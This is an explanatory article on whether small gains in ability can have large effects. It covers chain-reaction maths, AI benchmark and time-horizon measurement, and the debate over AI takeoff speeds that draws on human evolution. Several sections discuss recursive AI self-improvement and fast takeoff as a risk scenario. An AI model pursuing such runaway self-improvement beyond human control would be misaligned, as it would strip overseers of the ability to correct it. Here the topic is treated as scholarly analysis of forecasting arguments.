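# Can Small Gains in Ability Have Large Effects? Capability Thresholds in Humans and AI

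## What is a capability threshold, and what makes a gain modest?

A capability threshold is a level of ability near which a small gain greatly changes what an agent can bring about. The idea comes up in the study of human origins, because apes with somewhat larger brains came to dominate the others. It also comes up in arguments over whether steady improvement in AI systems will have steady effects.

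A common illustration is the nuclear chain reaction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would end in human extinction, use it in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these go on to split other atoms. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor*, a textbook chapter, defines the factor *k* as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A pile that starts with N neutrons therefore has N × *k*ⁿ of them after n generations. With 1,000 neutrons at the start, two nearly identical piles behave as follows:

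| Generations | Neutrons at *k* = 0.99 | Neutrons at *k* = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 904 | 1,105 |
| 100 | 366 | 2,705 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | about 21 million |

An average of 0.04 neutrons means that the reaction has almost certainly died out. The same process goes on inside the uranium whether *k* is just below 1 or just above it, and, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, adding a little more uranium moves *k* smoothly from one to the other. But the total number of neutrons changes greatly as *k* approaches 1. Below 1, each starting neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, including itself, which is 10 at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. At 1, the total no longer has a limit.

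Enrico Fermi's team crossed this threshold in Chicago in December 1942. According to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Fermi calculated that his pile would reach *k* = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. With layer 57 in place, the team drew out a control rod in stages. Each time the radiation rose and levelled off, until Fermi ordered one more withdrawal of twelve inches and correctly predicted that the radiation would keep climbing. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page by Yudkowsky and Soares, puts *k* at 1.0006, enough for the radiation to double every two minutes. It did so for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold. A further 0.65% would have made the reaction explosive.

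The story shows that a small change can have this kind of effect, but it is not evidence that intelligence works the same way. A reader of the 2008 essay made this point in the comments, arguing that the economist Robin Hanson, with whom Yudkowsky was debating, did not need to deny that chain reactions exist. Fermi also knew from theory where the threshold was before he reached it. Yudkowsky himself conceded that a uranium pile repeats one process, whereas an AI that improves itself has to invent a new improvement each time.

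### Inputs, ability and power

Arguments about thresholds link three quantities. Inputs are what goes into making an agent, such as brain size or the computing power that a company spends on training. Measured ability is how well the agent does on tests. Power is how much it can change events in the world. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), argue that the word "intelligence" conflates ability with power and that this has spoiled much of the debate. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe "a long causal chain" between gains in capability and effects on society.

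A threshold is a steep stretch in the relation between two of these quantities, and it matters which two. The effect of an input on power is a product:

(power gained per unit of input) = (power gained per unit of ability) × (ability gained per unit of input)

Either factor can make the product large. If a slightly bigger neural network can suddenly do arithmetic, the link between input and ability is steep. AI researchers call an ability emergent when it seems absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. A capability threshold in the strict sense is a steep link between ability and power, as when a slightly better locksmith can open a safe he couldn't open last year. The comparison of humans with chimpanzees relates brain size directly to power, so on its own it doesn't show which link was steep.

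### A step, a steep curve and a loop

The word "threshold" is used for three different shapes. The simplest is a true step. A person whose longest jump is 3.9 metres can't cross a four-metre ditch, but one who can jump 4.1 metres can. Steps often come from the rule for counting success. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a pass/fail metric that flips from 0 to 1 while the underlying score rises continuously. If an examiner chose the pass mark, finer grading makes the step disappear, but a step set by the width of a ditch is real, however smoothly the jumper improved.

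A steep but smooth curve passes through every intermediate success rate. The usual model is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the agent's ability, D is the difficulty of the task and α sets the steepness. Success rises from 12% to 88% as C moves from 2/α below D to 2/α above it, so making α ten times larger makes this range of ability ten times narrower. Someone who sees only one agent on each side of the transition, and none within it, can't tell a steep curve from a step.

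In a feedback loop, the threshold is the point at which the process sustains itself. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the version that worries AI researchers, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. Crossing the threshold changes almost nothing at first, and the two piles in the table differ by only 2% after one generation. In a pile, *k* stays roughly where Fermi set it, because neutrons do not add uranium. In the AI loop, the multiplication factor would change as the designer improved. It would rise if skill made improvements easier to find and fall if the easy ones ran out.

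### How researchers measure ability

Most numbers about AI ability come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with checkable answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that this average gives little idea of why a model succeeds, where it fails or how its abilities carry over to anything outside the test. Benchmarks also measure only a limited range of ability. A model that scores 0% may be close to solving the tasks or nowhere near, and a score of 100% doesn't show how much harder the tasks could get before the model started to fail.

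Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around the narrow range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It assigns each model a single ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and relates them with the logistic formula above. It then finds the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both.

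The resulting units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, at 150. A ten-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but a point does not correspond to any amount of work, money or influence. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture what a model can do. In their data, Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images.

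A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it did not have even odds on every task of that length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

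A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster than people do. Writing for METR (2026) in January, one of the metric's designers corrected other misreadings. Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that an AI can take over, partly because some work is worth handing over only at a success rate of 98% or more. The measurements are also rough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In an analysis that March, METR (2026) reported that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and that none of its roughly 230 tasks is longer than 30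 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that any value above 16 hours is unreliable. The metric is therefore least reliable for the strongest models, which anyone looking for a threshold would most want to measure.

### Smooth on one scale, sudden on another

The same AI models can improve at a steady pace on one of these measures and explosively on another. Ho and colleagues found that the ability score C of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. They also found that C predicts the time horizon quite well, through the formula

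time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

so that each year's 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6. Neither graph is the true one. Scores on single tests can move faster still in the steep part of their curves. In Epoch AI's data, two small OpenAI models from August 2025, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, stood at 138.8 and 142.0 on the ECI. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the lower-ranked model solved 8% and the other 19%.

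This is why METR's smooth trend does not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. They are right that smooth growth in time horizons does not guarantee smooth growth in power, but it is no sign of a coming jump either. They also admit that nobody knows how far today's AI is from any threshold, and that the thresholds that mattered for humans may not matter for AI, since AI models had some command of language and science from the beginning.

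### What counts as modest

Suppose a system's accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%. That is a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, but it cuts errors tenfold, from ten in a thousand to one in a thousand. The odds of a correct answer rise from 99:1 to 999:1, about the same factor as when accuracy rises from 50% to 91%. Ho and colleagues derive ability from a logistic curve, so their method treats those two improvements on the same test as about equal gains in C.

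The uranium pile behaves similarly. Raising *k* from 0.99 to 0.999 is an increase of less than 1%, but it multiplies the total number of neutrons by ten because *k* is now a tenth as far from 1.

A gain is modest only relative to some scale, and someone who picks the scale afterwards can make almost any gain look small or large. The claim that a small gain had a large effect is therefore testable only if the gain is measured independently of the effect. One possible scale is the resources used. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, which is a big difference to a zoologist but a small one next to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Another is time at the usual rate of progress. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts,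 searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. It called a jump moderate if it delivered between 10 and 100 years of progress at earlier rates, and large if it delivered 100 years or more. AI moves too fast for those units, but the same method works with shorter ones. If a month's ordinary progress in ability greatly extends what a system can bring about, there is a threshold, but if the same change takes five years of progress, the gain in ability was not modest.

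### Policy thresholds and human level

A policy threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards, as with the safety levels that AI companies define for their own models. People choose policy thresholds, whereas a capability threshold is a fact about how ability relates to power, so the two can fall at different levels. A cautious developer would set its policy threshold well below the level where it expects trouble, while a misinformed one might set it too high or at a level where power changes little.

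"Human level" is a poor guide to both capability thresholds and the size of a gain. AI ability is very uneven by human standards, and METR expects time horizons across economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its January post put the coffee-making horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about two minutes, which is little evidence of how well the model can break into computers. An outcome depends on the skills it requires, and strength in one of them can make up for weakness in another. Chess programs overtook the world's best players by searching vastly more positions, while their judgement of any single position was still cruder than a grandmaster's.

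Reaching human level may not be enough for a large effect. An AI that did a researcher's job exactly as well as a person, at the same speed and cost, would amount to one more researcher. A large effect would have to come from greater speed, lower cost or many copies.

A single weakness can also hold back everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that poor long-term memory may be holding back current AI in this way, and that something could "click" once developers fix it. A system would cross this kind of threshold when the weakest skill required for the outcome became good enough, and its average score across dozens of benchmarks might hardly change.

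## Did a small change in the brain give humans their power over other apes?

The human and chimpanzee lineages split about seven million years ago. More than eight billion people now live across every continent. There are a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, and their survival depends largely on what people do with their forests. Several writers on AI treat this difference as their main evidence that a small gain in ability can bring a large gain in power.

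The philosopher Nick Bostrom begins chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014) with it. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, he attributes humans' dominant position to a slightly expanded set of cognitive functions. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares set the argument out in more detail:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same parts, such as a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. Humans have no extra "engineering" module that would explain how they got to the Moon.
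2. The main difference in gross anatomy is size. Human brains are three to four times larger.
3. The difference built up gradually, as our ancestors' brains became slightly bigger and slightly better.
4. The difference in power is enormous, and it opened up quickly by the standards of evolution.

They infer that intelligence has at least one threshold and that AI will probably cross one too. Neuroscientists can check the claims about anatomy, but the assumption that brain growth gave humans their power over other apes is much harder to check.

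### A scaled-up primate brain

Neuroscientists used to regard the human brain as an exception among mammals, with an overdeveloped cortex (the folded outer layer) and about 100 billion neurons. Suzana Herculano-Houzel tested this by turning brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in a few small samples to estimate the total. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes the human brain as "a linearly scaled-up primate brain". The average is 86 billion neurons, according to the introduction to *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), an interview by MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. The human brain's cellular composition is ordinary for a primate, although its number of neurons is remarkable.

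The human brain is "scaled-up" in the sense that it has the measurements one would expect of a primate brain with that many neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that this is true of its mass, the volumes of grey and white matter in its cortex, and the ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain. Some other primates have a higher ratio.

Chimpanzees have an estimated 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. The usual estimate for humans is 86 billion, about three times the chimpanzee figure. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence supports anything from 61 to 99 billion for humans, which would put the ratio between 2.2 and 3.5 if the chimpanzee estimate is right. The claim that humans have a larger brain of the same general type is still well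 supported.

Brain size alone doesn't predict power, though. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found that an African elephant's brain is about three times larger than a human's and has 257 billion neurons. But 97.5% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and only 5.6 billion are in the cortex. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* reports that the human cortex holds a fifth of the brain's neurons, which would be roughly 18 billion.

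Counting cortical neurons therefore puts humans ahead of elephants. An older measure, the encephalization quotient, compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. The human brain is about seven times as large as expected for a mammal of our size and three times as large as expected for a primate. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that the quotient doesn't explain how capuchin monkeys and gorillas compare in ability. Someone who tries enough measures will find one that puts humans first, so a top ranking is weak evidence that a measure tracks what matters for ability.

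Researchers also disagree about whether the human brain is "slightly upgraded" as well as larger. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a more developed prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that is important for planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats early twentieth-century figures that put this region at nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. But when Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and others counted neurons in 2016, they found no relative expansion in humans (university announcement in Neuroscience News, *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, 2016). Neuron counts don't show whether the neurons are connected differently, and other researchers still report that human brain anatomy and development diverged from those of other primates in important ways.

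The genetic change may have been small. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the size of the human brain mainly to growth that continues at the foetal rate into early infancy, because a few regulatory genes are expressed differently. According to the paper, the brain of the aye-aye, a Madagascan lemur, has departed further from the early mammalian pattern than ours has. But a small genetic change can have a large anatomical effect, and a human brain has three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's.

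The human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, considers this normal for a primate with so many neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy stops other apes from growing larger brains, and that human ancestors overcame this limit. Herculano-Houzel thinks they did so by cooking. If she is right, their behaviour had to change before much of the brain's growth could happen.

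### Most of the power came after the growth

The dates below are approximate, and the brain volumes are typical values for fossils or living people.

| Event | Years ago | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee lineages separate | 7 million | probably about 400 cm³ |
| *Australopithecus* walks upright in Africa | 3–4 million | 400–500 cm³ |
| Early *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million | 600–900 cm³ |
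| First *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 1,300–1,500 cm³ |
| First farming | 12,000 | no larger |
| Industrial revolution | 250 | no larger |

The first members of our species had brains about as large as ours, but the species did not farm for the first 96% of its history. When farming began, there were probably a few million people. The population has since grown more than a thousandfold, and people have developed steel, antibiotics and nuclear weapons, without any further growth of the brain. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours and some of the highest encephalization quotients on record, but they died out about 40,000 years ago without ever farming.

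One participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion concluded that people 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to anyone with the internet. Another replied that Palaeolithic humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. This means that some of humans' power did come early. Hunter-gatherers with stone tools could live in Siberia and cross the sea to Australia, but they couldn't support cities or change the climate.

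A long delay does not rule out a threshold, since a feedback loop can start slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that human know-how multiplied by 1.0006 each generation, the same factor as in Fermi's pile. It would have grown about a thousandfold over the roughly 11,500 generations between the first *Homo sapiens* and the first farmers, but too slowly for anyone alive at the time to notice.

The delay makes it harder to explain human power by the brain alone. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. The same mutation is unlikely to have arisen in all of them at once, but a warmer and more stable climate would have affected them all. Later gains depended on writing, trade and larger populations, so although a brain of modern size may have been necessary for all of this, it was clearly not sufficient.

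In the reading group's discussion, another participant asked why Bostrom treats general intelligence as the source of humans' power. If humans became powerful because they passed on knowledge more effectively, then better ways of storing and communicating knowledge should bring power, but it is less clear that cleverer individuals would. However, individual intelligence and shared knowledge are hard to separate, because an individual has to be clever enough to learn what others know. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, for example, don't learn algebra.

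### Earlier growth that brought no such power

The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a simpler objection in his review of *Superintelligence*, quoted in the reading group's notes. He argued that long before humans appeared, brains had grown by far more than they did in the last step from ape to human, yet that growth gave no species control of the planet. Bostrom had suggested that a superintelligent computer might be to a human what a human is to a mouse. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?"

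Neuron counts support his premise. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a chimpanzee has about 400 times as many, but a human has only three times as many as a chimpanzee. Mice stand in here for the first mammals, which were about as small. If power rose steadily with the number of neurons, the gap in power between those early mammals and chimpanzees should be much larger than the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

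Someone who believes in thresholds can accept all of this. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, which came before the threshold, with the step from chimpanzee to human, which crossed it. He says each step increased the number of neurons roughly fourfold, but the first produced a somewhat cleverer animal and the second produced one that could conquer the world.

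Davis's objection does refute the idea that more intelligence always brings proportionally more power. In the only record we have, most increases in brain size had modest effects. Someone who expects AI to gain great power by becoming somewhat more intelligent than humans therefore needs a reason, beyond the human case, to think that small gains just above our level would also have large effects.

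### Christiano: evolution was selecting for something else

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, accepted that the human case looks abrupt but denied that it tells us much about AI. He argued that natural selection favored chimpanzees that could find food, avoid leopards and compete with rivals, and that these tasks have little to do with designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Humans would never have evolved without some overlap, but it is small enough that a few simple changes might make a chimpanzee far better at any of those last three. Selection never made those changes because they would have done little to help a chimpanzee have offspring.

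Selection also can't favour a skill for its usefulness to an animal's distant descendants, and it acts only weakly on benefits to the group. A group of humans benefits enormously if its members pass on what they learn, but Christiano thinks the individual who teaches barely benefits. A trait that would eventually let a species dominate the world can therefore be almost useless to the first animals that have it.

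But the rewards can change quickly when an animal's way of life changes. Once cultural skills became useful to our ancestors, selection started to improve them, and many easy improvements were available. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions, although the products are the same.

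Christiano argues that whatever a process is optimising changes gradually, while everything else can change abruptly. Evolution was optimising reproductive success, and humanity's power over the world was a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, will always be aiming at usefulness. If a simple change would make their systems much more useful, they will already have made it, so usefulness should rise fairly steadily. He grants that abrupt changes often happen within the training of a single model, but not across the field as a whole.

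He also put a limit on how far the human case should change anyone's mind. Take two hypotheses: that intelligence has thresholds even when someone selects for it directly, and that it improves smoothly under direct selection. By Bayes' rule, seeing the human jump multiplies the odds of thresholds against smoothness by

P(jump if there are thresholds) / P(jump if progress is smooth).

The top of this fraction can't exceed 1. The bottom is at least *p*, the probability that Christiano's account of evolution is true if progress is smooth, because his account would produce the jump anyway. The odds of thresholds can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/*p*, which is 2 for someone who puts *p* at one half and 20 for someone who puts it at one in twenty.

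*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an early critique, doubts that a difference in targets explains so much. It argues that evolution can move only in small steps, so if those steps led to a rapid rise in ability, some small changes must produce large gains. A developer who searched for such changes on purpose would be more likely to find them, and could also take bigger steps. A commenter who sided with Christiano replied that there needn't have been any sudden jump. Evolution may have begun to select for general intelligence very late and then made continuous progress that was fast only by geological standards.

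The growth of the brain fits the commenter's description. The brain tripled in size over some 280,000 generations, an average increase of 0.0004% per generation. If there was a sudden jump, it was in what brains made possible, not in the brains themselves. Fossils don't show how well each generation could reason, so we can't tell from them how sudden any such jump was.

### Ngo: would developers do any better?

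In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo split Christiano's reply into two claims and gave each a probability, which he called very rough. He gave 50% to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AI systems. If the claims were independent, the probability that both are true would be 15%.

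Ngo finds it striking that no other animal has even a primitive language, including parrots, which are physically able to form words. He considers three explanations for the lack of advanced cultural skills in other species:

| Explanation | Ngo's credence that it matters most | If true |
|---|---|---|
| Such skills are not very useful without near-human general and social abilities | 40% | Favours sudden gains |
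| They would be useful, but selection doesn't directly favour them | 45% | Favours Christiano |
| They are too complex to evolve without those other abilities | 15% | Favours sudden gains |

One view is that culture isn't useful to most animals but becomes useful fairly suddenly as other abilities improve, for instance because animals copy one another more accurately or live in larger groups. Another is that culture is too complex for most animals and requires other skills first. Ngo gives the example of human infants, who learn language easily but may be able to do so only because of a long history of selection for general cognitive skills. An AI might likewise learn an important skill quickly once it had the skills that one depends on.

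There is a good argument for the explanation that suits Christiano best. Language is useless to a lone speaker, listeners risk being lied to, and honest speakers risk getting nothing in return. But other kinds of cooperation have overcome such obstacles, often by starting among relatives, and chimpanzees do help one another. If a primitive culture was even more useful than those kinds of cooperation, Ngo finds it hard to see why it never started in the same way. He still considered this explanation the most likely, because he can imagine people successfully breeding chimpanzees for cultural skills within a few thousand years.

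Ngo's doubts about developers come partly from the history of AI. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, researchers largely dismissed the approach that now underlies almost all advanced AI. Ngo also suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

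Christiano could answer that overlooked ideas rarely cause sudden jumps when someone discovers them, which is broadly what AI Impacts found in other technologies. Ngo responds that AI research depends on computing power, which keeps growing. A new idea that adds a fixed amount to performance matters less as computers improve, but one that multiplies performance causes a bigger jump the later it comes. For example, an idea that doubles performance adds 10 units when computers deliver 10, and 1,000 when they deliver 1,000.

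Developers may also fail to select for the abilities they want. Ngo thinks they might train a system on whatever demanding tasks are easiest to score and hope its skills carry over to other work, as happened with GPT-3. The useful abilities would be a by-product of training, much as science was a by-product of selection for survival and reproduction.

A comment on Ngo's essay, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, objects that Christiano's argument needs people to be aiming at the right thing, not to be better than evolution at finding improvements. That is a fair reading of Christiano, and it makes the 30% less damaging to his argument. It doesn't answer Ngo's last point, though, because developers who train on convenient tasks are not aiming directly at usefulness. Ngo ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff, meaning a rapid passage from roughly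 human ability to far beyond it.

### Pope: culture removed a bottleneck that AI never had

In April 2023, Quintin Pope gave another reason to set the human case aside in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden leap in an AI's abilities across many domains. Pope argues that humans went through something similar because animal learning is wasteful in an unusual way.

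When an animal dies, almost everything it learned is lost. Its offspring inherit its genes and start learning again. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second, or about 1.2 billion over a generation of 20 years. Evolution makes one adjustment to the genes in that time. Even if humans pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, that is about 120,000 adjustments per generation, so he estimates that culture changes about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

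These figures are guesses, and a change in a brain is not obviously comparable to a change in a species' genes. But the gap is so large that his conclusion can hold even if the figures are far off. If people passed on only a millionth of what they learned, culture would still be over a thousand times faster than genetic evolution.

On this account, brains could have improved smoothly, and the change came when learning began to accumulate across generations, making use of a huge capacity that had been wasted. Pope sees no comparable waste in AI. Developers put most of their computing power into training a single large model, rather than training billions of systems for a lifetime each and then deleting what they have learned to make one small change to the design. They usually train the next model from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power that reusing the old training would not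 help much. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, for instance if AI systems speed up AI research, but he considers that a separate mechanism that needs its own evidence.

His argument depends on correctly explaining what happened to humans, and a reply titled *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* disputes that anyone has done so. Modern children learn far more from their elders than young chimpanzees do, but this difference could be a result of the change that set humans apart, rather than its cause. By analogy, the reply notes that chihuahuas are much more loyal and harmless than wolves, yet nobody thinks their ancestors became chihuahuas because they had a hidden surplus of those traits.

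### Yudkowsky's answers in 2021

Yudkowsky responded to Christiano in a written exchange in September 2021, much of which Alexander's post summarises. He agreed that natural selection had not favoured our ancestors for their ability to develop technology, but drew the opposite lesson. Building a nuclear power station requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no ape ever needed, and evolution could not have selected for each of these skills separately. It selected our ancestors for chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting one another. Brains good at those tasks turned out to be good enough for nuclear physics too, with the help of later inventions that required no further change in the brain.

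Yudkowsky takes this to be a fact about intelligence, whatever evolution was selecting for. It means that only a modest number of genetic changes separate the design of a chimpanzee's brain from one that generalises enormously more widely. If blind selection for making handaxes could find such a design, AI developers might find something like it too. His account also offers an explanation for the long delay before farming. The general ability evolved first, and people could then make inventions that used it without further evolution.

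He conceded that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers select for generality, as they were already doing. He described GPT-3 as general in a shallow way, able to handle a wide variety of problems because it had memorised patterns from vast amounts of text, but reasoning less deeply than a chimpanzee. He allowed that systems of that kind might become useful gradually. He did not accept that this is the only path, or that gradual usefulness is the natural default and the human case an odd exception.

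Yudkowsky accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance. The differences between evolution and AI development are a reason to be less sure that AI will follow the human pattern, but not a reason to expect a smooth curve. He was disputing *p* in the calculation above. He said that theories that explain away the few awkward data points often don't have a high prior probability.

Christiano argued that before any system could transform the world in a day, earlier systems would be able to do it in a month, and they would transform it first. He thought culture overtook genetic evolution when it became equally fast, and he expected AI to overtake human researchers in the same way. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution, and doubted that anyone could measure this. He has a point, but the problem affects his own view too, because without such measurements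 a jump is no easier to establish than a smooth crossing.

The timing matters less than it may seem. Alexander notes that the passage from chimpanzee to human took seven million years, which is a long time. It included intermediate species such as *Homo erectus*, which probably had some language and spread over much of the Old World. But evolution had been producing complex animals for about 500 million years. If we scale that period to the history of AI since 1955, the passage from chimpanzee to human would take about one year. Alexander calls the comparison forced, and nobody has given a reason why the two histories should run at proportional speeds. He came to agree with Christiano that the chimpanzee example shouldn't carry much weight, though Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

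### How far one case can go

Human evolution shows that small gains in ability can bring large gains in power. A long series of changes, each too small to notice, turned an ape with little influence over its surroundings into one that can alter the atmosphere.

We can't learn from the human case alone how often a small change has such a large effect. Only a species that has become powerful will ask how it did so, so we would see a success like ours in our own past even if such successes were extremely rare. For comparison, Ngo suggests other great leaps in evolution, namely the origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appeared. He also considers invasive species, which show how much can change without any gain in ability. European settlers brought a few dozen rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century. These rabbits were no cleverer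 than the ones left behind, but within a lifetime their descendants numbered in the hundreds of millions.

We also can't tell from the human case which change was responsible. Our ancestors' brains, hands, diet, language and social life all changed, partly because of one another. In the *Superintelligence 8* discussion, one contributor lists three candidates from the research literature. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon emphasises the use of symbols, the linguist Noam Chomsky emphasises recursion (the ability to nest one phrase inside another without limit), and the psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasises the ability to share goals and intentions. Researchers can't rerun the last seven million years without one of these abilities, but they can compare living animals with children to work out what each ability would add.

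## How can language and learning from others act as a threshold?

Chimpanzees also learn from one another. Field researchers have counted 39 of their habits, including ways of using tools and grooming, that are common in some groups and absent from others. But Lewis and Laland point out in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012) that even for chimpanzees' most complex tools, it is hard to rule out that one clever individual invented them alone. Humans have cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent, such as those needed to build a particle accelerator.

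The psychologist Michael Tomasello attributes the difference to copying fidelity, the chance that one individual passes a skill on correctly to the next. People imitate closely, teach, and explain things in words, so each generation keeps most of what the last one achieved and can add to it. He compares this to a ratchet, which doesn't slip back. If he is right, our ancestors may have needed only to become somewhat better at copying for skills to start building up over generations.

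### Copying a skill down a chain

Suppose that one person invents a skill, a second copies it from the first, a third from the second, and so on. Each copy comes out right with probability *p*, and the first bad copy ends the chain. The inventor certainly has the skill, the next person has it with probability *p*, and the one after that with probability *p*². The expected number of people who ever have it is therefore

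1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*).

If each person passes on knowledge correctly with probability *p*, the chain of people who receive it has an average length of 1/(1 − *p*). That is 10 people at *p* = 0.90, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Halving the error rate, 1 − *p*, therefore doubles the average length from any starting point. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo uses the step from 90% to 95% to support the view that culture can become useful fairly suddenly. The same formula applies to a uranium pile below *k* = 1, with *k* in place of *p*.

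A single chain of learners always breaks eventually, so it has no true threshold. A threshold appears if each person with the skill has more than one learner on average. If each has *m* learners on average, and a fraction *p* of them pick up the skill, each holder produces *m* × *p* new holders. When *m* is 1.1, the skill dies out if 90% of learners succeed, because each holder produces only 0.99 new ones, but at 92% each produces 1.01, and the skill can spread until everyone who might learn it has done so.

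A skill must also last long enough for someone to improve it. If each holder has a 5% chance of finding an improvement and a probability *p* of passing the skill on, a chain of learners produces an average of 0.05/(1 − *p*) improvements before it breaks. That is half an improvement when *p* is 90%, one at 95% and five at 99%.

Lewis and Laland tested this idea with a simulation. A group starts with two of ten basic skills that its members could invent from nothing. In each of 5,000 events, the group invents another basic skill, combines two of its skills, modifies one, or loses one. Lewis and Laland varied the probabilities of these four events and ran each setting ten times. They used the loss rate to represent how accurately people copy skills, rather than simulating copying directly, because badly copied skills disappear sooner.

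When more than half of the events were losses, culture stayed poor and the group sometimes had no skills. At a loss rate of 0.5, a little culture built up, and at 0.4, far more did. The loss rate alone explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of how rich and complex the culture became. The rate of combination explained 30% and the rate of modification 10%, while the rate of inventing basic skills had no significant effect.

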